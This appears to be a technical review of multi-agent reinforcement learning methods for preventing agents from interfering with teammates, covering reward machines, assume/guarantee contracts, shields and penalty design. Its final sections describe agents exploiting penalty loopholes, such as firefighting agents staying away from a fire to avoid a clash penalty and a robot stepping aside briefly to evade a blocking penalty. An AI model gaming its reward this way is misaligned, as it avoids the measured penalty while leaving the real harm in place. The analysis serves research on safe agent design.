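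A designer could use the policies from isolated training as the solo stage and then add a joint stage. But a collision penalty would not clear the doorway, because a parked robot does not run into anything and its teammate can learn to stop before reaching it. The joint stage would need a team reward, or a definition of conflict that includes blocking.

Later systems introduce other agents in different ways. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), two agents learn together to collect pellets, and others join one at a time. Only the newcomer learns, while the policies of the earlier agents stay fixed. This avoids having every agent change at once, and the researchers trained teams of up to eight this way. But the earlier agents cannot learn to make room for a newcomer. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins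 with opponents that are invisible and impossible to hit, then makes them visible and solid. Its agents race against each other, so they have no team reward.

Designers also use stages to control when penalties take effect. In *IMAGINE* (2026), agents that explored a building together stopped moving when each collision carried a penalty of 3. *Generalizable Collaborative Search-and-Capture in Cluttered Environments* (2025) starts with a collision penalty of 10, while agents learn to move and follow a target, and raises it to 20 in the last two of five stages. *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves a team of drones to harder scenarios only when the team's success rate is high enough and its collision rate low enough. Some episodes return to earlier scenarios so that the drones do not forget them. These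 penalties apply to collisions, so they too would not penalise an agent that blocks others without touching them.

### Mixing solo and team episodes

In *Emergence of Collective Open-Ended Exploration from Decentralized Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Bornemann, Nisioti and colleagues (2023) trained two agents with separate networks, choosing at random before each episode whether the agents would share an environment or each work alone in its own. The agents had to complete three subtasks in a row, such as activating landmarks or combining objects. When they shared an environment, both earned a reward whenever either completed a subtask.

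Bornemann and colleagues compared agents that trained only in team episodes with agents that spent half their episodes alone. After team-only training, one agent was much more skilled than the other, and the pair failed at the third subtask in most episodes. The researchers attribute this to the shared reward, which also reinforces whatever the less active agent was doing. In a solo episode, an agent earns a reward only for its own work. Adding solo episodes narrowed the gap in skill and made the pair more successful when they worked together. The solo episodes served part of the purpose of subtask rewards in LOTaD, without requiring anyone to split the task.

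The mixed training also prepared the agents for some tasks that neither could do alone. In a new task, one agent had to stay at a pressure plate and keep activating it while the other took an object to a machine. The pair succeeded in 45 per cent of trials. Often both agents activated the plate, walked away and hurried back when it switched off, until one of them went to look for the object instead.

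These results provide little evidence about physical blocking, because the agents could pass through each other. The researchers allowed this to reduce the training noise caused by agents interfering with each other. If the agents had been solid, only the team episodes could have taught them to clear a doorway, and mixing in solo episodes would have given them half as many chances to learn it.

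## Checks and contracts that rule out interference

Training agents one at a time is more convenient than training them jointly. To keep that convenience, a designer can check beforehand that the separately trained agents will work together, or restrict what each agent may do. These methods depend less on setting the penalty to the right size, and some of them deal with mistakes that no penalty on the agent responsible could prevent.

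### A mistake that agent 2 cannot learn to avoid

In Corazza and colleagues' Generator Task, agent 2 must not start the generator until agent 1 has closed the leaking pipe, but agent 2 learns only that the door is open. The table shows the three orders in which both agents can complete their subtasks.

| Order of events | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward | Team's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe, door, generator | 1 | 1 | 1 |
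| Door, pipe, generator | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Door, generator, pipe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Agent 2 observes the door and then the generator in every row, so a penalty based on these events must be the same in every row. If the penalty is less than 1, agent 2 still gains by starting the generator and does so as soon as it can. If it is more than 1, agent 2 never starts the generator and the team always fails.

A designer could instead penalise agent 2 for starting the generator within, say, 20 steps of the door opening. This would protect the team only if agent 1 always closed the pipe in that time, and it would waste 20 steps whenever the pipe was already closed. Penalising agent 1 for unlocking the door too early would work better, because agent 1 knows whether it has closed the pipe.

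### Using knowledge about the order of events

The building in the Generator Task makes even that penalty unnecessary. A one-way ramp stops agent 1 from going back to the pipe after it unlocks the door. If it unlocks the door first, it can never finish its subtask, so it learns in isolated training to close the pipe first. Only the first row of the table can happen. The original check still rejects the split, because it compares the machines on every order of events, including impossible ones.

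Corazza and colleagues let the designer add the missing knowledge as a causal diagram, which links statements about events. Here the diagram states that once agent 1 has unlocked the door, it will not close the pipe. They convert the diagram into a small automaton C, which enters a rejecting state if the pipe closes after the door opens. The split is then valid if

R ∥ C is bisimilar to (R₁ ∥ … ∥ R_N) ∥ C

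where R is the team's reward machine, R₁ to R_N are the agents' machines, and ∥ means running machines side by side. Neither side gives a reward for a sequence that C rejects. The team's machine and the agents' machines disagree only about the third row of the table, which C rejects, so the split passes.

Corazza and colleagues prove that every split that passes the original check also passes this one. The bounds on the team's probability of success also carry over, provided that the diagram matches the environment, which the check cannot confirm. If someone replaced the ramp with stairs, the split would still pass with the old diagram. But if agent 1 were retrained in the altered building, it would choose whichever order was quicker, and agent 2 might start the generator during the flood.

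The same knowledge can shorten training. If agent 1 unlocks the door first, it would normally wander on the wrong side of the ramp until the episode ended. Corazza and colleagues combine its reward machine with the automaton, assign −1 to entering the rejecting state, and calculate the highest reward the agent can still earn from each stage. If this is 0, the training program ends the episode. Unlike the −1 in an accident-avoidance machine, this one can't deter agents, because they can't reach the rejecting state. It only marks a dead end in the calculation, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best.

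Over 50 runs of the Generator Task, separate training converged in about a tenth as many steps as a central learner. The central learner also improved when it received the causal knowledge, so the knowledge was useful even without splitting the training. In a second test, the Laboratory Task, both agents must go to the right tool for either a fire or a radioactive spill. Agent 1 can detect only heat and agent 2 only radiation. Separate training solved this task too, again in far fewer steps than the central learner. These experiments used correct diagrams, so they don't show how badly a team would do with a wrong one.

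### Working out a plan before training

The split in the Generator Task lets agent 1 act in either order, and only the ramp makes it choose the right one. Varricchione and colleagues instead work out a plan for the whole team and derive each agent's reward machine from it. The designer writes the team task as a logical formula and supplies an abstract model of the environment, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in them and what each agent can observe. A program called a model checker then looks for a plan in which each agent takes the same action in all situations it cannot tell apart.

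Varricchione and colleagues do not discuss the Generator Task, but their method could find the right order even without the ramp. When the door is open, agent 2 cannot tell whether the pipe is leaking or closed, so the plan must have it start the generator in both cases or in neither. Suppose that, in the model, starting the generator counts as a failure unless the pipe is already closed, and that both agents can see whether the generator is running or has failed. Then the only plan that works has agent 1 close the pipe before it unlocks the door. Agent 1's machine contains only this order, so agent 1 gets no reward if it unlocks the door first.

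The formula can also include an invariant, which is a rule that must hold throughout the task, such as "no decoration is broken". Breaking the rule sends each agent's machine to a sink state. Whether this costs reward depends on the task:

- If the task is simply to keep the rule for ever, breaking it gives −1 and everything else gives 0.
- If the task is to reach a goal while keeping the rule, breaking it gives 0 and reaching the goal gives 1.

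Varricchione and colleagues admit that the difference is counterintuitive, but they need it for their proof. When the only rewards are 0 and 1, an agent's expected undiscounted reward equals its probability of success. If breaking the rule gave a reward of -1, an agent that succeeded 90 per cent of the time and broke the rule 10 per cent of the time would have an expected reward of 0.8 instead of 0.9, and the bounds would no longer apply.

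An agent that breaks the rule still loses the reward for the goal. This can be a weak deterrent, as with other sink states worth 0, especially at the discount factor of 0.9 that Varricchione and colleagues use in their grid experiments.

The proof that agents can safely learn alone has two main conditions. Every agent must be able to observe when the rule has been broken, and the abstract model must be a "safe abstraction", meaning that for every step in the model, some joint policy carries it out from any matching situation in the real environment. A doorway that one robot can block may well meet the second condition, because there is a joint policy in which that robot steps aside for the other. But the condition requires only that such a policy exists, and robots that train alone have no reason to learn it.

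Varricchione and colleagues tested invariants only with a single agent, which had to bring coffee and mail to an office without stepping on decorations. With ordinary Q-learning, the agent learned faster from the generated machine than from a hand-written one. It learned more slowly from the generated machine when the algorithm also used what each step would have earned at other stages, probably because that machine allowed only one order of collecting the items. Because the agent had no teammate, the test provides no evidence about interference. Planning can also be slow for large teams. The model checker needed 23 hours for the rendezvous task with 25 agents.

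### What a contract contains

Cyrus Neary, who co-developed the original method of isolated training, has since worked on a version with explicit agreements between agents. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, give each subtask a contract that sets out what the agent may rely on and what it must achieve. A contract consists of

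- a subtask, meaning one or more events that the agent has to bring about;
- an automaton that tracks whether each event may be needed later, is needed now or is no longer needed;
- a time limit for each event;
- the probability with which the agent must succeed within that limit;
- a rule for choosing which event comes next.

Any agent that can meet a contract's terms may take it on, because contracts do not name agents. Contracts also treat repeated events separately. In a puzzle called Chess-Maze, a king, a knight and a rook press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. On one of the routes, the team has to press the yellow plate twice. The knight can make the first press, because only the knight can jump over the walls around the plate, and the rook can make the second.

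This lets a designer split a task without searching through event sets. Klukas and Neary build one three-stage automaton for each event and prove that together these automata always reproduce the team's machine, provided the team can still finish from every stage. The designer would therefore have to remove a failure sink, like the one in the Generator Task, before splitting the task.

### Taking turns and idling

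Klukas and Neary allow agents to affect each other, but assume that every agent has an idle policy, a way of waiting that disturbs neither the other agents nor the environment. The team works on one event at a time, and all agents not needed for that event follow their idle policies. The active agent's surroundings then change as they would if the others were absent, so it can train alone. In Chess-Maze, an idle piece stays where it is, which is harmless because pieces can share a square.

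The guarantees combine easily because the policy for each event must reach the required success rate from every position in which earlier events could have left the agent and the environment. If a task takes six events in a row and each succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time, the team succeeds at least 0.99⁶, or about 94 per cent, of the time. The designer can also replace one agent's policy without retraining the others if the new policy meets the same contract.

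Klukas and Neary estimate success rates from 128 test episodes per policy, with random starting positions, and note that the estimates are not certified. Even if all 128 episodes succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With six events, failures at that rate would lower the team's success rate to about 87 per cent, and the success rate from the worst starting position could be below the average.

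Klukas and Neary's algorithm alternates between assigning contracts, training the agents and measuring the results. After about 940,000 training steps in Chess-Maze, the king succeeded at the first yellow plate only 1 per cent of the time. The algorithm then switched to another route and reassigned several events to different pieces. The resulting team completed the maze in the one demonstration run they recorded.

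The experiments also compared the contract method with LOTaD, ATAD and agents that each received the whole task. The three environments were Cooperative Buttons, Four-Buttons and the Overcooked kitchen Asymmetric Advantages. Over five random seeds in each environment, the contract method reached 100 per cent success in the final tests, while the reliability of the other methods varied. Its teams sometimes took slightly longer to finish, because the agents work one after another.

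In a separate timing test with three seeds, the other methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train as the contract method. In the kitchen, the median was about 2 minutes for the contract method and 23 to 24 minutes for the others. The test measured the time to train for a fixed number of steps, not the time to reach a given success rate. The contract method also used simple tables while the others trained neural networks, so the difference may have little to do with contracts.

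The choice of environments matters more for interference, because Klukas and Neary tested the three in which Shah and colleagues found that agents cannot obstruct each other. They did not test Repairs or the kitchen with the narrow corridor, where an idle agent can be in the way.

### When waiting is not harmless

If a robot stops in a doorway after delivering its box, standing still there causes harm, so the combined guarantee no longer holds, even if each robot met its contract in training.

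A designer who knows about the doorway could add the event "robot 1 has left the doorway" to the team's machine, before the second robot's turn. Leaving would then be a subtask with its own reward. Chess-Maze already has events like this, where a piece has to step off a plate before the team can continue. If the box has to stay in the doorway, no idle policy can help and the task needs to change. Klukas and Neary leave for future work both agents that disturb others while idle and contracts that several agents carry out at the same time.

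An earlier contract method allows agents to act at the same time. In *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023) train each agent alone against a simulated opponent that controls its neighbours. The opponent always chooses the behaviour that is worst for the learner, within the limits of what the neighbours have promised. For instance, if a teammate has promised to stay in a doorway for at most five steps, the learner trains against one that stays for all five at the worst moment, and it can learn to wait. The success rates in these games give a lower bound on the team's success rate.

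Kazemi and colleagues use a grid of nine traffic lights to show that guarantees that depend on each other can be worthless. Suppose each controller guarantees to prevent congestion at its intersection as long as its neighbours do the same. If all nine intersections are congested, no guarantee has been broken, because no controller's neighbours have met the condition. The guarantees have to work step by step. All intersections start uncongested, and each controller guarantees that its own will be uncongested at the next step if its neighbours' are uncongested now. Each agent must therefore track its neighbours' progress at every step, through messages or observation. DQPRM does not require this tracking.

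### Shields

A shield is a program that prevents an agent from taking actions that could break a safety rule. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) describes two common designs. Either the agent can choose only from safe actions, or it can propose any action and the shield replaces unsafe ones. With the second design, the agent also learns from an invented experience in which its unsafe proposal earned a penalty, so no accident has to happen for it to learn from the penalty.

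A shield for a whole team normally needs every agent's intended action as input. Melcer and colleagues split it into one shield per agent, so that the agents don't have to communicate. Their algorithm starts with one safe combination of actions and adds further actions for each agent as long as every possible combination remains safe. Where agents compete for space, this gives one of them "right of way". Agents with these shields never broke the safety rule, and they did about as well as agents with a central shield. However, because the starting combination is arbitrary, the algorithm may give right of way to the wrong agent.

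*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses promises to solve this problem. In its basic example, two robots are at opposite ends of a narrow doorway. Each can enter or wait, and the only danger is that both enter. If each robot's shield has to allow for anything the other might do, neither robot is ever allowed to enter. If robot 2 promises to wait, robot 1's shield can let robot 1 enter.

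A contract here is a set of promises, one per agent. It has to pass two tests before training:

1. The promises together must imply the team's safety rule.
2. From the start onwards, each agent must always have at least one permitted action, and no combination of permitted actions may break a promise now or lead to a situation where the agents can no longer keep them all.

For the second test, a program starts with all possible situations and repeatedly removes those where a promise is broken or no suitable set of actions exists, until there are none left to remove. The contract passes if the starting situation remains. Because the program tests all the promises at once, they may depend on each other without the problem that Kazemi and colleagues describe.

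During training, the agents try the contracts that passed and favour those that bring the team more reward. The selection rule resembles LOTaD's but gives less weight to older results. Agents change contracts only between episodes, so the safety rule also holds while they learn. Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six environments, with three runs of a million steps for each setting.

| Environment | Safety rule | Contracts tested | Contracts passed |
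|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure Plate | The runner can always get back through the doors until it reaches the goal | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | No unloaded robot stays in front of one carrying a requested shelf in the queue | 1,369 | 16 |
| Connector | No agent blocks a route reserved for another | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland (railway) | No train gets into a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No agent tries to collect food without enough help | 4,097 | 390 |
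| Car Platoon | Every controlled car keeps a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 |

The ordinary method of giving each agent its own shield fails in the first three environments, where agents depend on a teammate staying put or getting out of the way. In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through. Without a guarantee that the others will stay on their plates, the runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways entirely. In the warehouse, whether the unloaded robot is still in the way after a step depends on both robots' moves, so neither can ensure safety alone. Contracts make workable shields possible in both tasks.

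In the other three environments, where ordinary shields exist, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary shields and approached the results of a shielded central learner, which controls all agents at once.

The agents in these experiments trained together, but a shield could also help agents that trained alone. Because the shield stays on after training, a robot would make way in the queue even if it had trained without other robots. It would still need enough information to work out which actions its shield permits, which can include its teammates' positions.

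A shield cannot make a team finish its task. Its rules describe what must never happen, so a team that stands still will often satisfy them. The rules in the table also do not limit delays in general, so a train that is not in a deadlock can wait longer than necessary without breaking them.

### What the designer has to know

All these methods require knowledge in advance, though not the same knowledge as a penalty.

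| Method | What the designer must know | What happens if this is wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Accident-avoidance machine | Which events are harmful | The agent has no reason to avoid the missing ones |
| Penalty for setting teammates back | What each teammate wants and what would slow it down | The agent protects the wrong things |
| Check with a causal diagram | Which orders of events are impossible | An unsafe split can pass |
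| Machines derived from a plan | The effects of abstract actions and what each agent observes | The agents may be unable to carry out the plan |
| Contracts with idle policies | A harmless way for every agent to wait | Success rates from training do not apply to the team |
| Contract-based shields | The safety rule and a model of every move that affects it | The shield may permit an unsafe action |

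Of these methods, an accident-avoidance machine requires the least from the designer, who only has to name the harmful events. The agent learns by trial and error which of its actions cause them. A shield for the same rule also needs a model of what each action can lead to. In the warehouse, Adalat and colleagues had to define a signal for failing to make way in the queue, and a designer could have attached a penalty to that signal.

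A shield requires this extra knowledge, but the designer does not have to work out how large a penalty should be. A shield that forbids an accident never lets the agent risk it to save time, whatever the discount factor. If the model is correct, the shield also works from the first step of training, whereas an agent usually has to cause some accidents before it learns from a penalty.

None of these methods would solve the Repairs task as it stands, because its designer does not know about the hazardous region in advance.

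## How interference penalties can make a team perform worse

A penalty meant to protect teammates can stop an agent from doing its own part, cooperating or helping. Most of the evidence comes from related penalties, such as those for collisions or failed coordination. Shah and colleagues used a sink worth 0 and compared teams only by reward, so their results don't show whether the original penalty of −1 makes agents idle or unhelpful.

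### Doing nothing

An agent that does nothing rarely causes an accident. Suppose, in an invented example, that an agent has only one way to attempt its subtask. If it succeeds, it earns 1 at step 10. If it has an accident, it loses 1 at step 5 and can earn nothing more. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a probability p of success, the attempt is worth

0.95¹⁰ · p − 0.95⁵ · (1 − p) ≈ 0.599 · p − 0.774 · (1 − p)

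Doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent should try only if p is above about 0.56. Without a penalty, the second term disappears and trying is never worse than doing nothing. For a penalty of c, the threshold for p is c / (c + 0.95⁵), which is about 0.11 when c is 0.1 and 0.93 when c is 10.

A penalty for accidents may make an agent give up when the team would do better if it tried. If an accident does no harm beyond failing the task, a 50 per cent chance of success is better than leaving the agent idle. A penalty that makes the agent give up makes sense only if an accident does further damage, such as breaking a robot.

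The chance of success also depends on practice. An agent that succeeds 10 per cent of the time early in training might later reach 95 per cent, but with a penalty of 1 it may learn to stand still before it gets that far.

With Neary and colleagues' settings, a single accident is enough to make an agent avoid a step that is nearly always safe. If the agent slips onto a decoration while walking past, it learns to avoid the step it was trying to take.

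The rest of the episode can correct this, because the agent keeps learning about the earlier stages while it moves at random in the sink. In 1,000 steps on a grid of 100 squares with five actions, it would repeat each step about twice. Each safe repetition shrinks the step's table entry to at most a fifth of its size, so it would go from −0.8 to −0.16 and then to −0.032. The agent would then be about a fifth as likely to choose the step as one it had never tried. Ending episodes at the sink to save time would remove this correction.

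### Experiments with idle agents

*ColorGrid* (2025) measured how penalties lead to inaction in a cooperative pair. A leader and a follower collect coloured blocks on a 32-by-32 grid and share all rewards. One of the three colours is the goal, and it changes from time to time. Only the leader knows the current goal, so the follower has to work it out by watching. The penalty for collecting a block of a wrong colour was always 1, but the researchers varied the reward for the right colour.

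| Reward for the right colour | Average for a random block | What the follower learned |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | To collect every block |
| 2 | 0 | To collect the right colour often, with some mistakes |
| 1 | −0.33 | To collect nothing |

The paper describes the last follower as "harmless but not helpful". These runs used a single random seed, so the exact scores mean little, but the behaviour follows the sign of the average.

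In *IMAGINE*, agents exploring a building learned not to move when collisions carried a penalty of 3. The paper also tested ending the episode at the first collision, but agents did about five times better when episodes had a fixed length. Ending an episode resembles a sink worth 0, since the agent loses only what it could still have earned. A sink without a penalty may therefore also slow learning, although collisions between exploring agents are probably much more common than the accidents a designer would list for a reward machine.

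Penalties don't always discourage exploration. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) trained two copies of a language-model agent to find objects, and penalised one of them for violations. The penalty was 1/40 of the reward for success. The penalised agent stopped repeating failed actions sooner, explored more places and later succeeded more often. A penalty this small would rarely deter an attempt. In the example above, it would do so only if the agent's chance of success were below about 3 per cent. Each copy also acted alone, and the failed actions taught it nothing new, so it lost little by avoiding them.

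### Getting idle agents to act

One remedy is to introduce the penalty gradually. In a version of *ColorGrid* where both agents knew the goal colour, the researchers raised the penalty from 0 to its full size between steps 4 million and 10 million of an 80-million-step training run. The pair's final reward averaged 32.8, or 48.8 if the agents also learned to predict the goal colour. With a constant penalty, the averages were −1.0 and −0.7, respectively.

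Phasing in the penalty was not always enough. With half as many blocks, agents without the prediction task stopped collecting as soon as the penalty began to rise. Followers that did not know the goal colour stopped too. The penalty has to stay low until the agent can tell good actions from bad ones, and a follower without the necessary information may never reach that point. A designer could start an accident-avoidance machine with a sink worth 0 and lower its value to −1 later, but *ColorGrid* offers only indirect support for this.

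The penalty's weight can also adjust automatically. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it rises when agents collide more often than a set limit and falls when they collide less often. If the limit is zero, even rare collisions raise the weight, so the method caps the weight. The designer still has to choose the cap, which determines how much task performance the agents give up for safety.

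No single penalty weight suits every task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) penalises single agents for proposing actions that a safeguard has to replace. A low penalty worked best in a navigation task where an obstacle always lay between the start and the goal. A simulated quadrotor needed a higher penalty to learn reliably.

Another approach is to give agents more information or more reason to explore. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) addresses single agents that become too cautious after early penalties by adding a learned estimate of safety to what they observe. The estimate can miss distant dangers, such as a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) reward teams for varied observations while limiting unsafe behaviour. Their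 agents matched or outperformed those trained with the usual methods at the task, with up to 50 per cent less unsafe behaviour.

A designer can also penalise standing still. *Investigating the Impact of Communication-Induced Action Space on Exploration of Unknown Environments* (2024) does this, except when an agent is communicating. But such a penalty gives agents a reason to leave when they should be waiting for a teammate, as at the headquarters in Repairs. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in teams of language-model agents, where shared rewards and idling penalties led agents to abandon their assigned roles. Those agents responded to descriptions of the incentives and were not trained on them, so the result is only suggestive for robots that learn from rewards.

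*IMAGINE* got its agents moving by rewarding only newly discovered area, but this may have created another problem. On a map where agents had to cross a central room to reach the other rooms, agents that shared more map information explored less overall, perhaps because they had learned to avoid places already on the map and so would not go back through the central room.

### Avoiding a risky joint action

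When agents learn together, a penalty can also make them avoid the actions that would be best if they cooperated. In this problem, called relative overgeneralisation, agents settle on a poorer combination of actions because each action in it earns more on average with a randomly acting partner than the actions in the best combination do. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced a small example, now known as the Climb Game, in which two agents choose an action at the same time and receive the same reward. The table uses the layout from *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019), with averages added for a partner that chooses each action a third of the time.

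| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses C | Agent 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Agent 2's average | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

The best result is 11, when both agents choose A. Early in training, however, each agent's partner acts roughly at random, so C has the best average for both, and they begin to choose it. Agent 1 then finds that choosing B while agent 2 chooses C earns 6 instead of 5. After agent 1 switches to B, agent 2 can earn 7 by switching too. They stop there because if one agent tries A while the other chooses B, both lose 30. If agent 2 chose only between A and B, it would have to choose A at least 73 per cent of the time for A to be agent 1's best action.

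The −30 acts like a large interference penalty for clashing choices. Claus and Boutilier vary the size of such a penalty in another game, where two good pairs of actions each earn 10, a safe pair earns 2, and combining an action from one good pair with an action from the other incurs the penalty. If an agent's partner acts at random, the good actions earn less on average than the safe one once the penalty exceeds 8. In the experiments, agents learned either of the good pairs less often as the penalty grew.

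Smaller penalties can have the same effect. In an example from *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two agents earn 3 if both choose action A and lose 6 if only one does. A is worth choosing only if the partner chooses it at least 40 per cent of the time, but an agent choosing at random among three actions picks it only a third of the time.

### Paying less attention to bad results

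Because the problem comes from averaging over a partner's mistakes, one solution is to give bad results less weight. A hysteretic learner uses a high learning rate when a result is better than expected and a low one when it is worse. A lenient learner ignores many bad results at first and fewer as it gains experience. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, ran each method 10,000 times on three versions of the Climb Game. The table gives the share of runs in which both agents learned to choose A.

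| Rewards | Ordinary Q-learning | Hysteretic | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 17% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Partly random | 18% | 75% | 99% |
| Fully random | 18% | 26% | 90% |

Random rewards mislead learners that give too little weight to bad results. In the partly random version, when both agents choose B, they receive either 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an agent that learns mainly from the 14s will prefer B to the certain 11 for A. Wei and Luke tuned each method separately for each game, so a designer with a new task might not do as well.

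Palmer and colleagues turned the Climb Game into a longer task in which two firefighters each pick up equipment and then meet at a fire. Explosives work best if both agents have them, but if they clash with a partner's extinguisher, both agents are penalised by 1. Palmer and colleagues' method keeps a range of normal rewards for each kind of equipment and discards episodes whose reward falls below that range, since a very low reward probably means that the choices clashed.

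When agents could see each other choose, lenient and hysteretic learners often found good combinations. They had more trouble when agents chose in separate rooms and the rewards were random. Even then, the new method usually led both agents to choose explosives, though it failed in a few runs with fully random rewards. The method requires someone to define beforehand which choices to track.

Ignoring bad results is a dangerous remedy for interference, because they may include the penalties for harming a teammate. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 half the time and causes an accident with a penalty of 1 the other half, for an average value of 0. A hysteretic learner with Wei and Luke's default learning rates, 0.1 for good results and 0.01 for bad ones, would come to estimate that value at around 0.82. It would therefore choose this action over one that always earned 0.5 and never caused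 an accident.

An alternative is to learn the value of combinations of actions. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) gives the example of two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal and get hurt if only one of them attacks. The method learns values for pairs of agents, so the risk of attacking alone does not lower the value of attacking together. Learning a value for every combination of the whole team's actions would take far more experience. Researchers still test new methods on this problem, and *QSIM* (2026) uses a version of the Climb Game because many algorithms converge on the safer rewards.

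Isolated training avoids relative overgeneralisation because no partner's exploration can make a good action seem bad. It also prevents the agent from learning which actions clash with a teammate's. Overgeneralisation could return if a designer added a penalty to the simulated shared events. In the experiments of Neary and colleagues, a simulated teammate is ready only 30 per cent of the time. If pressing a button earned 1 when the teammate was ready and led to a sink worth −1 when it was not, pressing it would be worth −0.4 on average. The agent would learn not to press it, even if its real teammate were always ready.

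### Changing which behaviour is best

Potential-based shaping, which pays an agent γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give states a higher potential Φ the further they are along a plan. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted payments add up to

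γ^T · Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The potentials of the states in between cancel out, because each is added once and subtracted once. If every final state has a potential of 0, the total depends only on the starting state. The agent can't change it by acting differently, so the ranking of its policies stays the same.

An agent that enters a sink with an ordinary penalty of −1 loses that reward permanently. If the designer instead gave the broken decoration a potential of −1, with a discount factor of 0.95, the agent would lose 0.95 when it broke the decoration, get back 0.05 at every later step, and receive 1 at the end. The discounted total is 0, so the potential could steer a learner away from the decoration for a while but would not deter one that had learned the full consequences.

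An agent rewarded only for its own subtask may do best by blocking a doorway or taking a risky short cut, so the penalty has to change its best behaviour. Shaping is safer if agents already receive a team reward that includes every harm the designer cares about. A further penalty can then distort their behaviour, for example by leading them to take long detours to avoid contact that does no damage.

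For teams, the proof guarantees only that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents learn. In the Climb Game, both agents choosing B is an equilibrium, although both choosing A is better.

Devlin and Kudenko found a similar effect with two agents that had to collect six flags and then reach a goal. When the shaping followed a joint plan that divided up the flags, the team learned to collect all six quickly. When each agent's shaping followed its own plan to collect every flag, agent 1 usually went straight to the goal and left the flags to agent 2. The team still collected all six but took longer. Both versions did better than no shaping, even though the individual plans conflicted.

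### Penalising help

A rule that stops agents from interfering with each other can also stop them from helping. Suppose agent 1 in Four-Buttons must press yellow and red, agent 2 must press green and blue, and the green button lies on agent 1's path. The team's machine counts green as pressed whichever agent steps on it. But if every event outside an agent's own set leads to a sink state, agent 1 learns to walk around the green button, even if agent 2 is far away.

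Shah and colleagues' definition removes this penalty, because only events that are in no agent's set lead to the sink. The help might still be wasted, though. Agent 2's machine moves on only when agent 2 detects the press, and under Neary and colleagues' method, agent 1 wouldn't report the press, so agent 2 would walk to the green button anyway. To benefit from the help, agent 2 would need to follow the team's progress, as agents in LOTaD do.

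The same restriction matters more when something goes wrong, because an agent that has learned to avoid the green and blue buttons won't take over if agent 2 breaks down. Huang and colleagues observed a related problem in teams of language-model agents, where those with fixed roles kept to their own tasks even when conditions changed. Teams did worst when their instructions were only partly specific, so making the roles vaguer was not a simple solution. These teams had no accident-avoidance machines, so the comparison is loose.

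Penalties for blocking can also prevent useful behaviour, because a delay to one agent doesn't always delay the team. In a hypothetical example, robot 1 can either carry its box through a corridor, blocking robot 2 for two steps, or take a longer route.

| Robot 1's route | Robot 1 finishes | Robot 2 finishes | Team finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the corridor | Step 30 | Step 22 | Step 30 |
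| The longer route | Step 40 | Step 20 | Step 40 |

The corridor saves the team ten steps. But if robot 1 blocks robot 2 at steps 10 and 11, and the discount factor is 0.95, a penalty of 0.08 per step is enough to make robot 1 take the longer route.

A threshold that exempts short delays, such as the one in SCRIMP, would solve this case. A more general solution is to penalise only delays to the team's finishing time. This requires the finishing time of every other agent, which a designer who trains agents one at a time may not know until the last agent is ready.

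### Harm that the penalty does not measure

Agents can also avoid a penalty without avoiding the harm it represents. In Palmer and colleagues' first version of the firefighting task, an episode ended, and the agents received the reward, only when both had reached the fire. Trained agents whose equipment clashed stayed away from the fire, so they avoided the penalty of 1 but left the fire burning.

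Palmer and colleagues responded with a limit of 10,000 steps, after which agents received the same penalty. Discounting makes this a weak deterrent. With their discount factor of 0.95, a penalty 100 steps away counts for about 0.6% of its full size, and one 10,000 steps away for practically nothing. A much shorter limit or a small penalty per step would give the agents more reason to finish, although a penalty per step can also encourage them to rush and get in each other's way.

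Penalties for blocking can have similar loopholes. Suppose a robot earns a reward for every step it scans parcels in a doorway, and loses 1 if it stays there for more than five steps in a row. It could avoid the penalty by stepping aside for one step out of every six, which would lose it only a sixth of its scanning reward. A teammate that needs three steps to get through would still be stuck. The penalty would have to count the steps the teammate waits, which a robot that trains alone never observes.

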